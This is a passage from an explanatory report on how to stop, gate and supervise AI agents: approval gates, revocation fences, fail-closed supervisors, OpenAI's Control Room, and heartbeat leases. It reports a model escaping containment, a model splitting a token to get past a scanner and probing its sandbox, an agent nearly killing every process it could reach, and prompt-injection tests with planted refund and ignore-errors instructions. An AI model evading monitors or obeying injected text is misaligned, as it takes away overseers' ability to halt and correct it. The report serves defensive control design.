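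The combination was rare in ordinary tasks. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls from GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer-service episodes. None of the 71 turns that contained a consequential action also contained a lookup. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time, although GPT-4o put two or more consequential actions into one reply in 9 of its 52 cases, while Claude never did. Khan therefore calls the gap *latent*, because it exists but the models' habits usually don't trigger it.

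Those habits depend on the task. When a job naturally contained two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Hostile text can also lead models to combine actions. Khan gave four models a support ticket with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. They requested the refund together with lookups in 121 of 400 runs, and all 121 refunds went out during the pause.

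There is less public evidence. Khan found thirteen direct reports of stop failures in the frameworks' issue trackers, including repeated actions and cancelled work that ran to completion. Five of them concern parallel approvals, but none describes an action that took effect while somebody was deciding. The agent with 200 invoices is probably one of the riskier cases, since independent payments are an obvious thing to batch.

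### A gate that every action must pass

Khan argues that a framework that runs actions in parallel has three options. It can hold back every parallel action until the approval resolves, leak by letting some run before then, or require permission for each action at a point that the framework's own scheduling does not control. Khan's repair, SoundGate, takes the last option and checks permission in a separate program.

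Before a tool acts, it sends SoundGate the identity of the run, a key that names the action, and a note of whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then works through a fixed list:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected it, refuse.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
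5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool contacts the outside world only after a release. A payment thread that survives a cancellation can keep computing, but its request fails at the first check. A restarted step fails at the second check. While the gate holds the payment for invoice 83, the agent can still read other invoices, because only consequential actions go through the gate.

The gate can block a duplicate action only if the repeat has the same key as the original. A key such as "Pay invoice 83" works because a restarted step will produce it again. If the harness generates a new key for each attempt, the gate can't detect the repeat. If two invoices share a key by mistake, the gate blocks the second payment, and someone has to notice the error and fix it.

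With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked, and the gate blocked every failure that Khan had found in the six frameworks. Khan proved the four safety properties only for a mathematical model of the gate's decisions, though the proof covers any number of runs and actions. A program also exhaustively checked smaller versions of the model with up to 74.8 million states. Another tool checked the actual code by trying the possible interleavings of competing threads in three small scenarios. For the rest of the code, the evidence that it matches the model comes from testing, in which 12 million random operations produced no disagreement between the two. The checks also exposed two bugs that earlier tests had missed, one of which could have released the same action twice.

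The gate adds little delay. In twenty τ-bench episodes it released all twenty legitimate writes, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds each, while a typical episode lasted about 37 seconds. If the gate saves each decision to disk before replying, so that cancellations survive a crash, a write typically takes 7 to 11 milliseconds. In that mode it handled about 12,000 requests per second from 128 simultaneous clients. The code that connects a tool to the gate is 22 lines of Python. Khan thinks the main work is finding every tool in a company's software that can act on the outside world.

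All of this depends on complete mediation, which means that every action must pass through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect one tool to the gate, its actions go out unchecked, whatever has been proved about the gate itself. In Khan's stronger arrangement, the operating system blocks every network connection except the one to the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with a visible error the first time somebody uses it. Files and messages between programs on the same machine need separate restrictions, because another program could act on them.

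The gate also doesn't treat an action with several external phases as a unit. If a card payment consists of an authorisation and a later capture, each needs its own check, and rejecting the capture doesn't cancel the authorisation.

### Cancelling work at another company

SoundGate blocks outgoing actions. Once a request has reached another company's service, stopping it depends on what that service supports. The two main protocols for such requests provide cooperative cancellation, which works only if the service acts on the cancellation request.

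Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server may ignore a cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it, or cannot cancel it. For longer jobs, MCP's *2663 tasks extension* lets the server reply with a task handle, which the client uses to check progress and collect the result. The client can send a cancel request at any time, but according to the MCP overview this is also cooperative, meaning the server may not stop the task.

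A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol for handing tasks from one agent to another. Under its specification, the receiving agent attempts a cancellation, but success "is not guaranteed", according to a survey by Zhan and colleagues. A2A also has no command for cancelling every task at once, so an operator has to list the tasks on each server and cancel them one by one.

This caution is reasonable, since a remote service may already have passed the commit point when the cancellation arrives. But the MCP specification advises clients to ignore late responses to cancelled requests. If the payment server captured the money for invoice 83 just before it received the cancellation, a harness that follows this advice would discard the server's confirmation and lose the evidence it needs for the ledger entry. A safer harness would record late responses but keep them away from the model.

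### Authority that outlives the process

By the time someone presses Stop, the invoice agent may have given its helper a login derived from its own. It may also have queued the payment for invoice 84 with the payment company, reserved funds for invoice 85, and scheduled a job to retry failed payments on Monday. All of these can now work without the agent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) calls them *carriers*, meaning anything that can preserve, pass on or use authority after the program that received it is gone.

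The finance department might now receive three reassuring pieces of news.

| News | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledged the cancellation | It received the request and may have tried to stop | It finishes a payment already under way |
| The agent's process has exited | One program on one machine has ended | The scheduled job runs on Monday |
| The agent's access token no longer works | The issuer rejects that particular token | The helper uses its own login |

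Even together, a revoked token, a stopped agent process and a cancelled task do not prove that the work has ended. The payment company accepted the request for invoice 84 while the token was valid. If it does not check authority again before paying, revoking the token will not stop that payment. Stopping the agent's process will not stop it either, because the company's queue runs separately, and the cancellation may have applied to a different task.

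Cancelling queued requests would not be enough either, because the next harmful request may not exist yet. In seven workflow benchmarks, Zhan and colleagues counted 76 harmful actions that were still preventable when a late alert arrived. Agents had issued only one of them by then. Other agents would have issued the remaining 75 later, after working with the faulty data.

### Retiring one grant of authority

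Zhu and Wang want a stop report that covers all of these routes. They start from an *authorization root*, the original grant from which later permissions derive. Here it is the finance department's permission to pay this batch. Each root has a version number, called an *epoch*, and every task, credential and message records both the root and the epoch. A *fence* is a check at the target system that rejects actions made under a withdrawn epoch. *Root-scoped quiescence* means that no listed target will accept anything more under the old epoch, and that the records account for what the targets accepted before their fences were in place.

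Suppose the batch permission is in epoch 7. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. A central ledger retires epoch 7 and moves the root to epoch 8 in a single permanent step. From then on, nobody can issue, extend or pass on authority under epoch 7. The same step fixes the list of systems involved and the list of messages already sent under that epoch.
2. The protocol identifies every carrier that relies on epoch 7, including the helper's login, the queued payment, the reservation and Monday's job.
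3. Each target installs its fence. A payment can still get through between the retirement of the epoch and the installation of the fence, so the target must issue a signed receipt for every such payment.
4. The systems account for messages in transit. Each message needs exactly one recorded ending: a named recipient accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired under an enforced deadline.
5. Each system signs a report on its own part, and a verifier checks whether the reports fit together.

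The fence at the payment company blocks the queued payment for invoice 84. Retiring the epoch does not block it, because the payment is already authorized. Unlike the internal version checks in a harness or model server, the fence works where the money would leave.

Accounting for messages is necessary because local reports can all be true while a request is still in transit. Suppose the helper's server sends a request to the payment company and then reports that it has no work left. The payment company reports an empty queue because the request has not arrived, and receives it a moment later. Computer scientists encountered this problem decades ago when trying to detect whether a distributed computation had finished, and solved it by counting messages as well as processes. Zhu and Wang use the same solution and match each message individually, so that one missing message can't cancel out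 one duplicate.

The verifier returns one of three results. *Quiescent* means that the evidence is complete and nothing can still act under the old epoch. *Not quiescent* means that the evidence shows something live, such as an open task or an unaccounted-for message. *Indeterminate* means that evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory. If a task is known to be live, the result is *not quiescent* even when other evidence is missing. Waiting longer never changes *not quiescent* or *indeterminate* to *quiescent*.

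For some services, an observer can never confirm that no work is pending. If a payment service offers neither a complete list of its pending work nor a fence, it can look the same from outside whether or not a delayed payment is waiting. An observer who declares it quiescent will be wrong if a payment is waiting, but one who never does so will be too cautious when there is none.

Zhan and colleagues stress-tested their controller on a 63-agent workflow in which activity records typically reached the central coordinator about 30 to 90 seconds late. Harmful actions got through after the alert in 21 of 22 runs. However, the controller released none of its holds early and never reported that it had contained the fault, so an operator would at least have known to keep looking.

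### Workers with authority from elsewhere

The helper may also be reading invoices for the tax department, which has given it separate permission. Killing everything below the invoice agent would interrupt that work. But if the helper is left running, it could use the tax department's permission to continue the retired payment job.

Zhu and Wang handle this by recording, for each piece of work, every minimal set of permissions sufficient to authorise it and which set it is using. If either the finance or the tax department could authorise the reading of an invoice, the work can continue without the finance permission. If a payment needs both finance and treasury permissions, losing either one ends it.

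Surviving work must go through a *rebind*, a single step that makes a new authorization decision under the other permission, replaces the old one and issues a receipt. The operation must stay the same, and its permitted effects cannot grow. The helper could finish reading an invoice for the tax department, but it couldn't relabel a supplier payment as tax work. The rule depends on accurate records of who authorized what. If those are incomplete, the answer is again indeterminate.

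### Seventeen test cases

Zhu and Wang prove that their verifier never wrongly declares quiescence, provided that the list of systems is complete, the fences work and the reports are authentic. They also built a working version on one machine and ran 17 test cases. The central comparison used a worker process that had already scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it:

| Intervention | Cases | Late action |
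|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only, acknowledged by the worker | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Old epoch retired, but no fence at the target | 1 | Accepted |
| Old epoch retired and fence installed | 2 | Rejected in both |
| The same, followed by a restart of the ledger | 1 | Rejected |
| The same, with a second process that started before the stop and held outdated information | 1 | Rejected |

The worker acknowledged the cancellation before it presented the action, so the comparison isolates the fence as the cause of the rejection. Other cases covered missing evidence, messages in transit, a rebind to another root and attempts to reopen a closed message. All 17 cases had the expected result. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered and then resealed with valid checksums.

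The suite tests whether the rules work as designed, but gives little evidence of how they would work in deployment. Its "actions" are entries in a local file, and names such as MCP and A2A stand for types of service that the tests never contacted. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases, the system and the checker. The guarantee also covers only the systems on the list.

In practice, one unreachable provider can block the certificate indefinitely, even if it has no work left. To get a positive answer for the invoice agent, the company would need the payment service to install a fence, list its outstanding work and sign the result. An MCP or A2A cancellation does none of these things, so for many of the services that agents use, the correct answer after a stop would probably be "indeterminate".

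## Failing closed when the supervisor breaks

A gate or a fence protects a company only while it responds. If the policy checker crashes partway through the invoices, the harness fails closed if it holds the remaining payments and fails open if it sends them.

Both terms apply only when no valid answer arrives from the checker. A checker that reads invoice 84 and refuses it is working normally, and neither setting helps if it mistakenly approves a forged invoice.

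Whether a harness fails open or closed can depend on one line of code. If it blocks a payment only when the checker answers "deny", an empty reply or an error page lets the payment through. If it pays only when the checker answers "allow", the same faults hold the payment. Both versions behave identically while the checker works, so ordinary testing won't reveal the difference.

Failing closed is not always fail-safe. An electric lock that stays shut in a power cut has failed closed, which suits a bank vault but could kill people at a fire exit. A *fail-operational* system keeps working through a fault, usually because it has backup components, such as the multiple flight computers on an airliner. A company can run two policy checkers for the same reason, but it still has to choose what happens when both are down.

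### Six ways to lose a valid answer

| Failure | What the harness receives | What failing closed requires |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | An error or a refused connection | Treating every error as a missing permission |
| Timeout | Nothing so far | A deadline, after which a late "allow" doesn't count |
| Malformed answer | A reply that is incomplete or concerns another action | Accepting only a complete reply that matches this action |
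| Stale policy | A normal-looking answer based on old rules | A version and an age limit for the rules |
| Network partition | Nothing, although the supervisor is running | A block on the agent's side of the broken connection |
| Tampering | Possibly a normal-looking answer | Proof of who produced the answer, and protection for the supervisor itself |

A stale policy and tampering are the hardest failures to handle, because the harness may have no sign that anything is wrong. A partition can instead mislead the operators, because their dashboard shows a healthy supervisor that the agents can't reach.

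Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested how the policy service in Oathpost, a product that checks each tool call before an agent makes it, handles several of these failures. The service can allow the call, deny it or require a person's approval, and it saves every decision in a database before it answers. If it can't save the decision, it returns an error instead, so a logging failure also stops the service from supervising the agent's calls.

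The service also compares the version of its own rules with the version in its policy engine, then evaluates the rules twice, once in that engine and once in separate Python code. If either check finds a difference, the service returns an error. This catches an update that reached only one of the two copies, but it would miss an update that reached neither.

Shaw injected 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, freezes, network partitions, slowness and full storage, in 70 runs with 155,946 requests. Every decision a client received had exactly one record. Shaw then sent 17,810 calls through the product's client library under three of the faults, and no call from a role set to fail closed ran without a recorded permission.

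The service saves each decision before answering the client, to avoid losing decisions that clients have already received. In a deliberately weakened version, the database confirmed entries before they were safely on disk, and crashes erased seven such decisions. The log is tamper-evident because each entry depends on the one before, but it still passed verification every time, since the entries left after losing the newest ones still form a valid chain.

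Slow responses caused the most discrepancies. The client waits two seconds for an answer, but 4,548 decisions (3.6%) arrived later than that. By then a fail-closed client has refused the call, but the log may still record an "allow", so an auditor can't treat a logged "allow" as proof that the action took place. Shaw ran everything on one laptop. The faults stopped or delayed the service but didn't corrupt its decisions, so the results don't extend to tampering.

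### The third state: unevaluated

A yes-or-no result can't show that a check never happened, so a supervisor needs a third result, *unevaluated*, for a rule it couldn't apply.

Oathpost's service records this state when it loses the store that counts an agent's recent calls. If the agent's role is enforcing and set to fail closed, the service refuses the request. For any other role, it carries on, treats the counts as zero, and marks the affected rules "not evaluated" instead of passed. Suppose a rule allows 50 payments an hour and the invoice agent, in one of these other roles, has already made 50. With the count treated as zero, the service would allow a 51st. An auditor could find the gap in the record later, but the payment would already have gone out.

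Several rules usually apply to one action, so the supervisor also needs a way to combine their results. If any rule returns a refusal, the supervisor refuses the action. If no rule returns a refusal but at least one is unevaluated, the whole check is unevaluated. The supervisor permits the action only if every rule passes. A supervisor that drops the unevaluated rules and counts the rest has failed open for those rules, even if it is set to fail closed.

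A checker can also run normally and still have no good basis for an answer. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, describe a design that treats this case much like a missing answer. A separate evaluator, which they call a Safety Oracle, gives each proposed action a safety score and an estimate of its own uncertainty. The surrounding system adds a second estimate, which is high when little earlier auditing covers this kind of case. Software outside the agent then applies a simple policy:

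1. If either uncertainty reaches its threshold, fail closed or halt, and send the case for an audit.
2. If the uncertainties are acceptable and the score is unsafe, block the action.
3. If the uncertainties are acceptable and the score is safe, allow it.

In Malomgré and Simoens's example, a hospital assistant drafts a reply to a patient who has reported a possible side effect and wants to know whether to keep taking a drug. The hospital has audited little advice of this kind, so the system withholds the draft and sends it for verification, even if the score is good. The organisation sets the policy, so it can match strictness to risk, for example by demanding more certainty for medication advice than for appointment reminders. The weak point is an evaluator that is confidently wrong in a well-audited area, because its answer passes both thresholds. Malomgré and Simoens show that the design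 runs in two scenarios and acknowledge that they don't yet have evidence for all its intended uses.

### Refusing an action and hiding its result

Some supervisors inspect only a tool's result, after the tool has run. If such a supervisor breaks, the harness can withhold the result from the model and log the event as a block. This may be enough for a tool that only reads, since the aim is to keep bad text away from the model. But it doesn't stop a payment, which has already gone through, and an agent that never sees the confirmation may pay again.

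The system has to fail closed before the commit point. A check on the results can also be useful, but the log needs a different label for actions whose results are withheld, such as "executed, result withheld". Otherwise an operator who counts blocked actions after an outage will include payments that went through.

### What existing designs do by default

PolicyGuard blocks the action on any error. The Sovereign Execution Broker refuses when it can't tell whether the agent's authority has been revoked. That case is easy to overlook because the credential may be genuine and unexpired. For years, by contrast, web browsers accepted website certificates if the revocation service didn't respond. An attacker who could interfere with the connection could also block that lookup, and the browser would then accept a revoked certificate.

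Other designs fail closed for only some tools. Shaw describes a system called Tracekit, which sorts tools into classes. While the component that signs its records is unreachable, Tracekit blocks tools in the closed class and lets those in the open class run. It later writes a signed record of the gap. The invoice agent's payment tool would belong in the closed class and its scan reader in the open one.

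Oathpost sets whether calls fail closed or open for each role, meaning the identity under which an agent acts. In the "closed" setting, the client refuses a call when it gets no answer. In "open with alert", the client saves a note on its own disk that the call is about to run without a decision, then runs the call and delivers the note later. This is much better than failing open silently, because someone can review the unchecked calls afterwards.

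Oathpost's documentation recommends "closed" for every enforcing role, but the product ships with "open with alert". If a company writes strict payment rules but never changes this setting, the supervisor blocks forbidden payments while it is working, but they go through during an outage. A role may tighten its organisation's default but not loosen it, which is sensible but gives little protection when the default is already the loose option. The client also stores a copy of the setting, so if an administrator switches a role to "closed" minutes before a crash, a client that hasn't refreshed its copy could still fail open.

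### OpenAI's Control Room

On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. In November, the company described a central system for stopping research workloads. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research workload that draws on a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, and "halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene".

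The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), gives the sequence:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and the actions of the model under test. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
3. When the job next requests output from its model, the inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks whether the job may continue.
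4. If Control Room has marked the job as terminated, the engine rejects the request.

So Control Room doesn't need to reach the agent or its harness. A harness that ignored every stop signal would still need the model's next reply to continue, and the engine wouldn't supply one.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission check. The engine stores recent answers to avoid querying Control Room for every request, so a job can keep running on a stored approval until the engine checks again. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and aims for an immediate stop. Storing answers for less time increases traffic to Control Room and gives less protection against brief interruptions, so removing the delay will probably require a more robust central service.

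If Control Room crashes, or if somebody shuts it down or tampers with it, the engine rejects all requests it governs until the service recovers. This fail-closed rule covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models, and the company is extending it to its other research. Its public services have separate arrangements for withdrawing a model. Failing closed is comparatively easy in research, because an interrupted training run wastes money and time but leaves no customer waiting.

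The rule protects against a failure of Control Room, but not of the monitoring system. In the sequence above, a job keeps running unless the monitor sends the job's ID to Control Room. If the monitor crashes and sends nothing, Control Room has no reason to mark the job. Heartbeats and expiring permissions are meant to cover this case by treating missing messages from the monitor as a fault.

The 35 seconds also start only after a person or program decides to intervene. One alert at OpenAI took about two and a half hours to lead to a manual stop, so shortening the last 35 seconds would have made almost no difference. Automating the decision helps much more, and OpenAI has done this for one kind of event. A job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news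 site 日本時事新聞.

Oathpost refuses a tool call but leaves the model running. Control Room withholds the model's next output, but a command that the harness has already started can still finish. The better choice depends partly on how the model reacts to a refusal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that often kept trying where earlier ones had given up. When a scanner blocked a request because it contained an authentication token, the model split the token in two and reassembled it at runtime. In another task, it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox. An agent like that could spend a long outage looking for a way around the block, so when the supervisor is down, the harness should both block the tools and stop calling the model.

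### What an outage costs

A supervisor that is available 99.9% of the time is down for 8.76 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If 100 agents each attempt 60 actions an hour, about 52,560 actions a year fall within the outages. A fail-closed system refuses or delays all of these actions instead of running them unchecked, as a fail-open system would.

The total depends heavily on how the components are arranged. The figures below assume that each component is available 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the others.

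| Arrangement | Downtime per year | Actions affected |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 8.76 hours | 52,560 |
| Two supervisors, either of which can give permission | 32 seconds | 53 |
| Two supervisors that must agree | 17.5 hours | 105,000 |
| One supervisor that also needs three other services | 35 hours | 210,000 |

If either of two supervisors can give permission, adding the second can nearly eliminate downtime, but an attacker needs to corrupt only one of them. Requiring both to agree means the attacker must corrupt both, but it can double the downtime because a fault in either one halts the work. The last row resembles Oathpost's service for a fail-closed role, which depends on a database, a counter store and a policy engine.

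It is optimistic to assume that checkers fail independently. Two checkers that share a database will both fail if the database does, and a faulty policy update can disable every copy of a checker within minutes.

The timing of downtime matters as well as the total. Spread evenly, 8.76 hours a year is 86 seconds a day, which would hardly delay an invoice run. A single outage of the same length could last the whole working day on which the invoices are due.

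A strict supervisor also slows decisions when it is working normally. Shaw found that saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. One customer could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second on the test laptop, though repeated measurements ranged from 19.4 to 63.9. The hundred agents above need fewer than two a second on average, so the limit matters mainly when an outage ends and all their held actions come back at once.

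### When blocking pays

A simple rule compares two expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that an unchecked action does harm, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of blocking it. Blocking pays when

*p × L > C*

Suppose one invoice in 2,000 is fraudulent or wrong, a bad payment loses $5,000, and holding an invoice for an hour costs 50 cents of somebody's time. The expected loss from paying unchecked is $2.50, which is more than the cost of waiting, so the harness should hold the payment. Now suppose the helper misreads one scan in 2,000, a misreading costs $10 to correct, and a delay costs 5 cents. The expected loss is half a cent, which is less than the cost of the delay, so the helper should keep reading. Within the same job, then, payments should fail closed while reading can fail open.

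If the harness holds actions for a later check rather than refusing them for good, the rule needs to account for the bad payments that the checker will miss even when it works. If the checker catches only 80% of bad payments, waiting for it prevents $2.00 of expected loss per invoice instead of $2.50.

The rule misleads most when people estimate *p* from ordinary days. Fraud may be more likely during an outage, because someone may have caused the outage to get a payment through. If one outage in fifty is an attack, and every payment sent during an attack is fraudulent, the average expected loss rises from $2.50 to about $102 per invoice. Allowing unchecked actions may therefore be the worse choice overall, even if they do no harm in nearly every outage.

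Expected loss is also hard to estimate for rare disasters. For a loss of $10 million, a probability of one in a million gives an expected loss of $10, and one in ten million gives $1. If blocking costs $5, the decision depends on which probability is right, and nobody has the data to tell. A small company also shouldn't treat a remote chance of ruin as equivalent to a certain loss of $10, even if the expected loss is the same. For actions that could cause such a disaster, a fixed rule to fail closed is safer than a calculation.

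*C* also changes over time. Holding an invoice for an hour does little harm, but holding it past the due date may bring a penalty or cut off a supply of parts. The sensible response is to bring in a person before the deadline, rather than let the harness switch to unchecked payments once the delay becomes expensive. The company's calculation may also leave out losses to other people, such as a supplier whose bank details leak.

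### The case against failing closed everywhere

If one in 2,000 actions is harmful, failing closed on the 52,560 actions caught in outages blocks over 52,500 good ones to prevent about 26 bad ones. A critic could reasonably say that isn't worth it for reading files or drafting text. The objection is considerably weaker for payments if the company holds them, because the good ones go out later and keep most of their value. Redundant supervisors further reduce the number of actions caught in outages. Blocking or delaying the remaining good actions is still a real drawback, but it is more a reason to sort actions by risk than to fail open.

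Failing closed is harder in time-critical work, because refusing an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. If an agent cancels fraudulent transfers and its supervisor crashes, a harness that refuses the agent's actions lets the fraud go ahead. Designers of such agents need to work out in advance what a safe halt would be. For example, the company might let the agent freeze transfers during an outage but not send money anywhere. The hospital assistant in the Alignment Flywheel has an easier fallback, since it can decline to answer and pass the case to a clinician. This works only if a clinician is available, and an outage that stops many assistants at once could send the staff more cases than they can handle.

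People also switch off safety equipment that gets in their way. An engineer who has lost an afternoon to a broken policy service may set the agent to fail open and forget to change it back. The company would then have been better off with a milder rule that its staff could tolerate. OpenAI has dealt with a related problem in the monitor it built for its persistent model, which can pause a session and lets the user resume after a false alarm. The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since tuned it to reduce needless interruptions. A user who resumes every session by habit has in effect disabled the monitor, so reducing false alarms is part of making it safe.

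Engineers still need an emergency exception for outages, or they will create their own. A good exception covers named actions, requires a second person's approval and expires automatically after a set time. It also has to work when the supervisor is down, so the company has to store the means of approval outside the supervisor.

The most serious objection is that failing closed gives attackers a way to halt the whole company. They can do it by knocking out the policy service, without stealing a credential or fooling a model. Failing open is worse because it gives them a working agent that nobody is checking. A halted invoice run can usually resume the next day, while a payment to a criminal's account may be impossible to recover. The balance can be different for a hospital or a power grid, where the interruption may itself be the harm the attacker wants.

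Each worker in Shaw's test system accepts 64 decision requests at a time and answers the next one with an error that looks to the client like a crashed service. The client library retries up to twice. If the service is still full, a role set to "open with alert" runs the call without a decision. An attacker could therefore get actions through unchecked simply by flooding the service with harmless requests, and an agent with many busy helpers could do the same by accident. Separate limits for each agent and reserved capacity for high-risk calls would help.

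Agents can also break their supervisors without any outside attacker. In one low-severity incident that OpenAI reports, a model whose commands kept hanging tried to clear them with an instruction that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. Only a timeout prevented this. A policy checker running there under the same account would have died too. Under a fail-open harness, the agent would then have worked faster, with fewer refusals, which is a bad incentive for any system that learns from what succeeds. Under a fail-closed harness, killing the checker stops the agent's own progress, which removes the most obvious benefit of sabotage but doesn't make it impossible.

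None of these objections justifies failing open on actions that are harmful and hard to reverse, but they are reasons not to use one setting for every action. A company that runs agents would do better to fail closed on payments, deletions and permission changes, let low-stakes, reversible work continue while logging it, and write specific fallback rules for jobs where inaction is dangerous.

### What a monitor that can only halt is able to enforce

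Part of this trade-off is logical, so better engineering can't remove it. Fred Schneider proved the central result in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered a monitor that watches a program's steps as they happen and whose only possible action is to halt the program before a step that would break the policy.

Such a monitor sees only one run of the program, and only the part that has happened so far. So it can enforce a policy only if every violation becomes definite at some particular step. Formally, for every run σ that violates the policy, there must be a number *i* such that every run beginning with the first *i* steps of σ also violates it. Computer scientists call such a policy a *safety property*, often summarised as "nothing bad ever happens". The term is narrower than safety in the everyday sense.

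"The agent never sends a payment without a valid permission" is a safety property because a violation happens at one step and nothing afterwards can undo it. "The agent never pays out more than $1 million in total" is also a safety property, and the monitor can enforce it by keeping a running sum. The monitor can therefore enforce rules about long sequences as well as single actions, provided it stores enough of the history.

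"The agent eventually pays every approved invoice" is a different kind of policy, called a *liveness property*. However long an invoice has waited, the agent might still pay it later, so no step definitely violates the policy. Halting the agent would only prevent the payment. A fail-closed supervisor can therefore guarantee that the agent makes no unchecked payments, but it can't also guarantee that the work gets done.

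The monitor also can't enforce some secrecy policies. Suppose the helper must reveal nothing about staff salaries. Its message reveals something if it would have been different had the salaries been different, and a monitor that observes only one run can't determine this. It can enforce a stricter policy instead, such as halting any helper that tries to send a message after reading the salary file, but this also blocks many harmless messages.

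Schneider's condition is necessary but not sufficient. The monitor must also be able to observe the relevant step, recognise the violation in time and prevent it. For example, a rule might require every payment to have a ledger entry within a minute. This is a safety property because a violation is definite once the minute runs out. But halting the agent doesn't stop the minute from running out, so a monitor that halts it after a payment and before the agent writes the entry causes the violation. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later showed that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can also suppress single actions or insert new ones. The fixed routine that writes the ledger entry during a stop is one such insertion.

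The same distinction explains why a harness needs a deadline for its supervisor. "The supervisor will eventually answer" is a liveness property, which no amount of silence can disprove, so a harness that waits for proof of a crash could wait forever. "The supervisor answers within two seconds" is disproved once two seconds pass without an answer, and the harness must then act without one.

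## Heartbeats and permissions that expire

OpenAI's Control Room stops a job only when the monitoring system sends a stop signal. A dead man's switch on a train instead stops the train when the driver stops responding. An agent can work the same way if its permission to run expires every few seconds unless a supervisor renews it. The agent then also stops if the supervisor crashes or the network fails, because no stop signal has to reach it.

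The *Sifa*, short for Sicherheitsfahrschaltung ("safety driving circuit"), is the German railways' version. In the common type, the driver holds down a pedal or button and must briefly release it every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't, a warning light comes on, then a warning sounds for a few seconds, and shortly afterwards the train brakes automatically. Requiring the release guards against accidents like the one near Sydney, because a slumped body can't let go of a pedal and press it again. The warnings give a distracted driver time to respond before the train brakes.

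### From heartbeat to expiry

A *heartbeat* is a message that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is still working. A *lease* is a permission that expires unless someone renews it. For the invoice agent, the two could work together like this:

1. The supervisor grants the agent a ten-second lease to make payments.
2. Every few seconds, the harness sends the supervisor a heartbeat.
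3. The supervisor checks that nobody has pressed Stop and that the policy checker is working. If so, it renews the lease.
4. The harness checks before each payment that the lease is still valid.
5. If the lease runs out, the harness sends no more payments, whatever the reason for the missing renewal.

Most of the protection comes from step 3. If the supervisor renews automatically, the lease shows only that two programs are running. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a login system that gives agents short-lived access tokens and revokes the underlying credential if the agent's machine fails a check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists other events that should end an agent's authority, including a changed prompt or model and poisoned memory. A supervisor could check for these at each renewal.

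The two sides also have to agree on when a lease ends. Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC*, describes a system for supercomputers, where a scheduler starts one job as many parallel processes. A small supervising program wraps each process, which counts as a *node*, and sends heartbeats for it. A group of servers called coordinators jointly grants the leases. Each node calculates the end of its lease as

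*expiry = time it sent the heartbeat + length of the lease − safety margin*

Suppose a node sends a heartbeat at 12:00:00, the coordinators grant a ten-second lease at 12:00:02, and the node receives it at 12:00:03. The coordinators treat the lease as expired at 12:00:12. If the node counts from when it sent the heartbeat, with a half-second margin, it stops at 12:00:09.5. If it counted from when it received the lease, it would continue until 12:00:13, a second too late. The coordinators can grant a lease only after the node sends the heartbeat, so counting from the heartbeat ensures that the node stops first, provided that the clocks run at nearly the same speed.

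Metere's rule requires a lease only for irreversible actions. A program can request permission from its wrapper before a step such as calling an outside service. In practice the restriction is broader, because the wrapper also has to control programs that never request permission. It checks the lease ten times a second and, if the lease has lapsed, pauses the program and everything it has launched. In one test, Metere ran 16 agents with ten-second leases and killed two of the four coordinators, which left too few to grant renewals. All 16 agents paused within 7.9 seconds, and they resumed about two seconds after the coordinators restarted.

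### Credentials that need a live parent

A lease that only the agent's own harness checks doesn't bind a helper on another computer. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) puts the check in the services that the helper uses. The parent agent signs a heartbeat every ten seconds and sends it to its helpers. A helper must attach a recent heartbeat whenever it proves its identity to a service. The service checks the signature with a stored key and the heartbeat's age with its own clock, so it doesn't need to contact a central authority.

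If someone kills the parent, its helpers stop once their heartbeats are too old. A helper can continue for at most the maximum age of a heartbeat, plus the interval between heartbeats, plus any clock error. With a maximum age of 30 seconds and an interval of 10 seconds, that is 40 seconds if the clocks agree.

Deochake tested a version with a 20-second limit, using five workers driven by GPT-4o-mini. After the parent died, workers with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in 44.7 seconds, and their tokens still had most of an hour left. Workers with heartbeat-bound credentials made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. In another test, a planted instruction told a worker to ignore authentication errors and keep going. The model followed the instruction, but all ten of its attempts failed.

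This works only if somebody kills the parent, because a misbehaving parent that is still running keeps its helpers' credentials valid. A thief who copies the parent's signing key can also produce heartbeats until the services start rejecting that key. Deochake recommends keeping the key in protected hardware, which makes it hard to copy but doesn't stop the parent from using it. If the company is worried about the invoice agent itself, the supervisor should sign the heartbeats.

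### False halts

Networks lose messages, so a system that halts after one missing heartbeat will halt often. Waiting for several misses in a row reduces false halts but lets the agent run longer after its supervisor fails.

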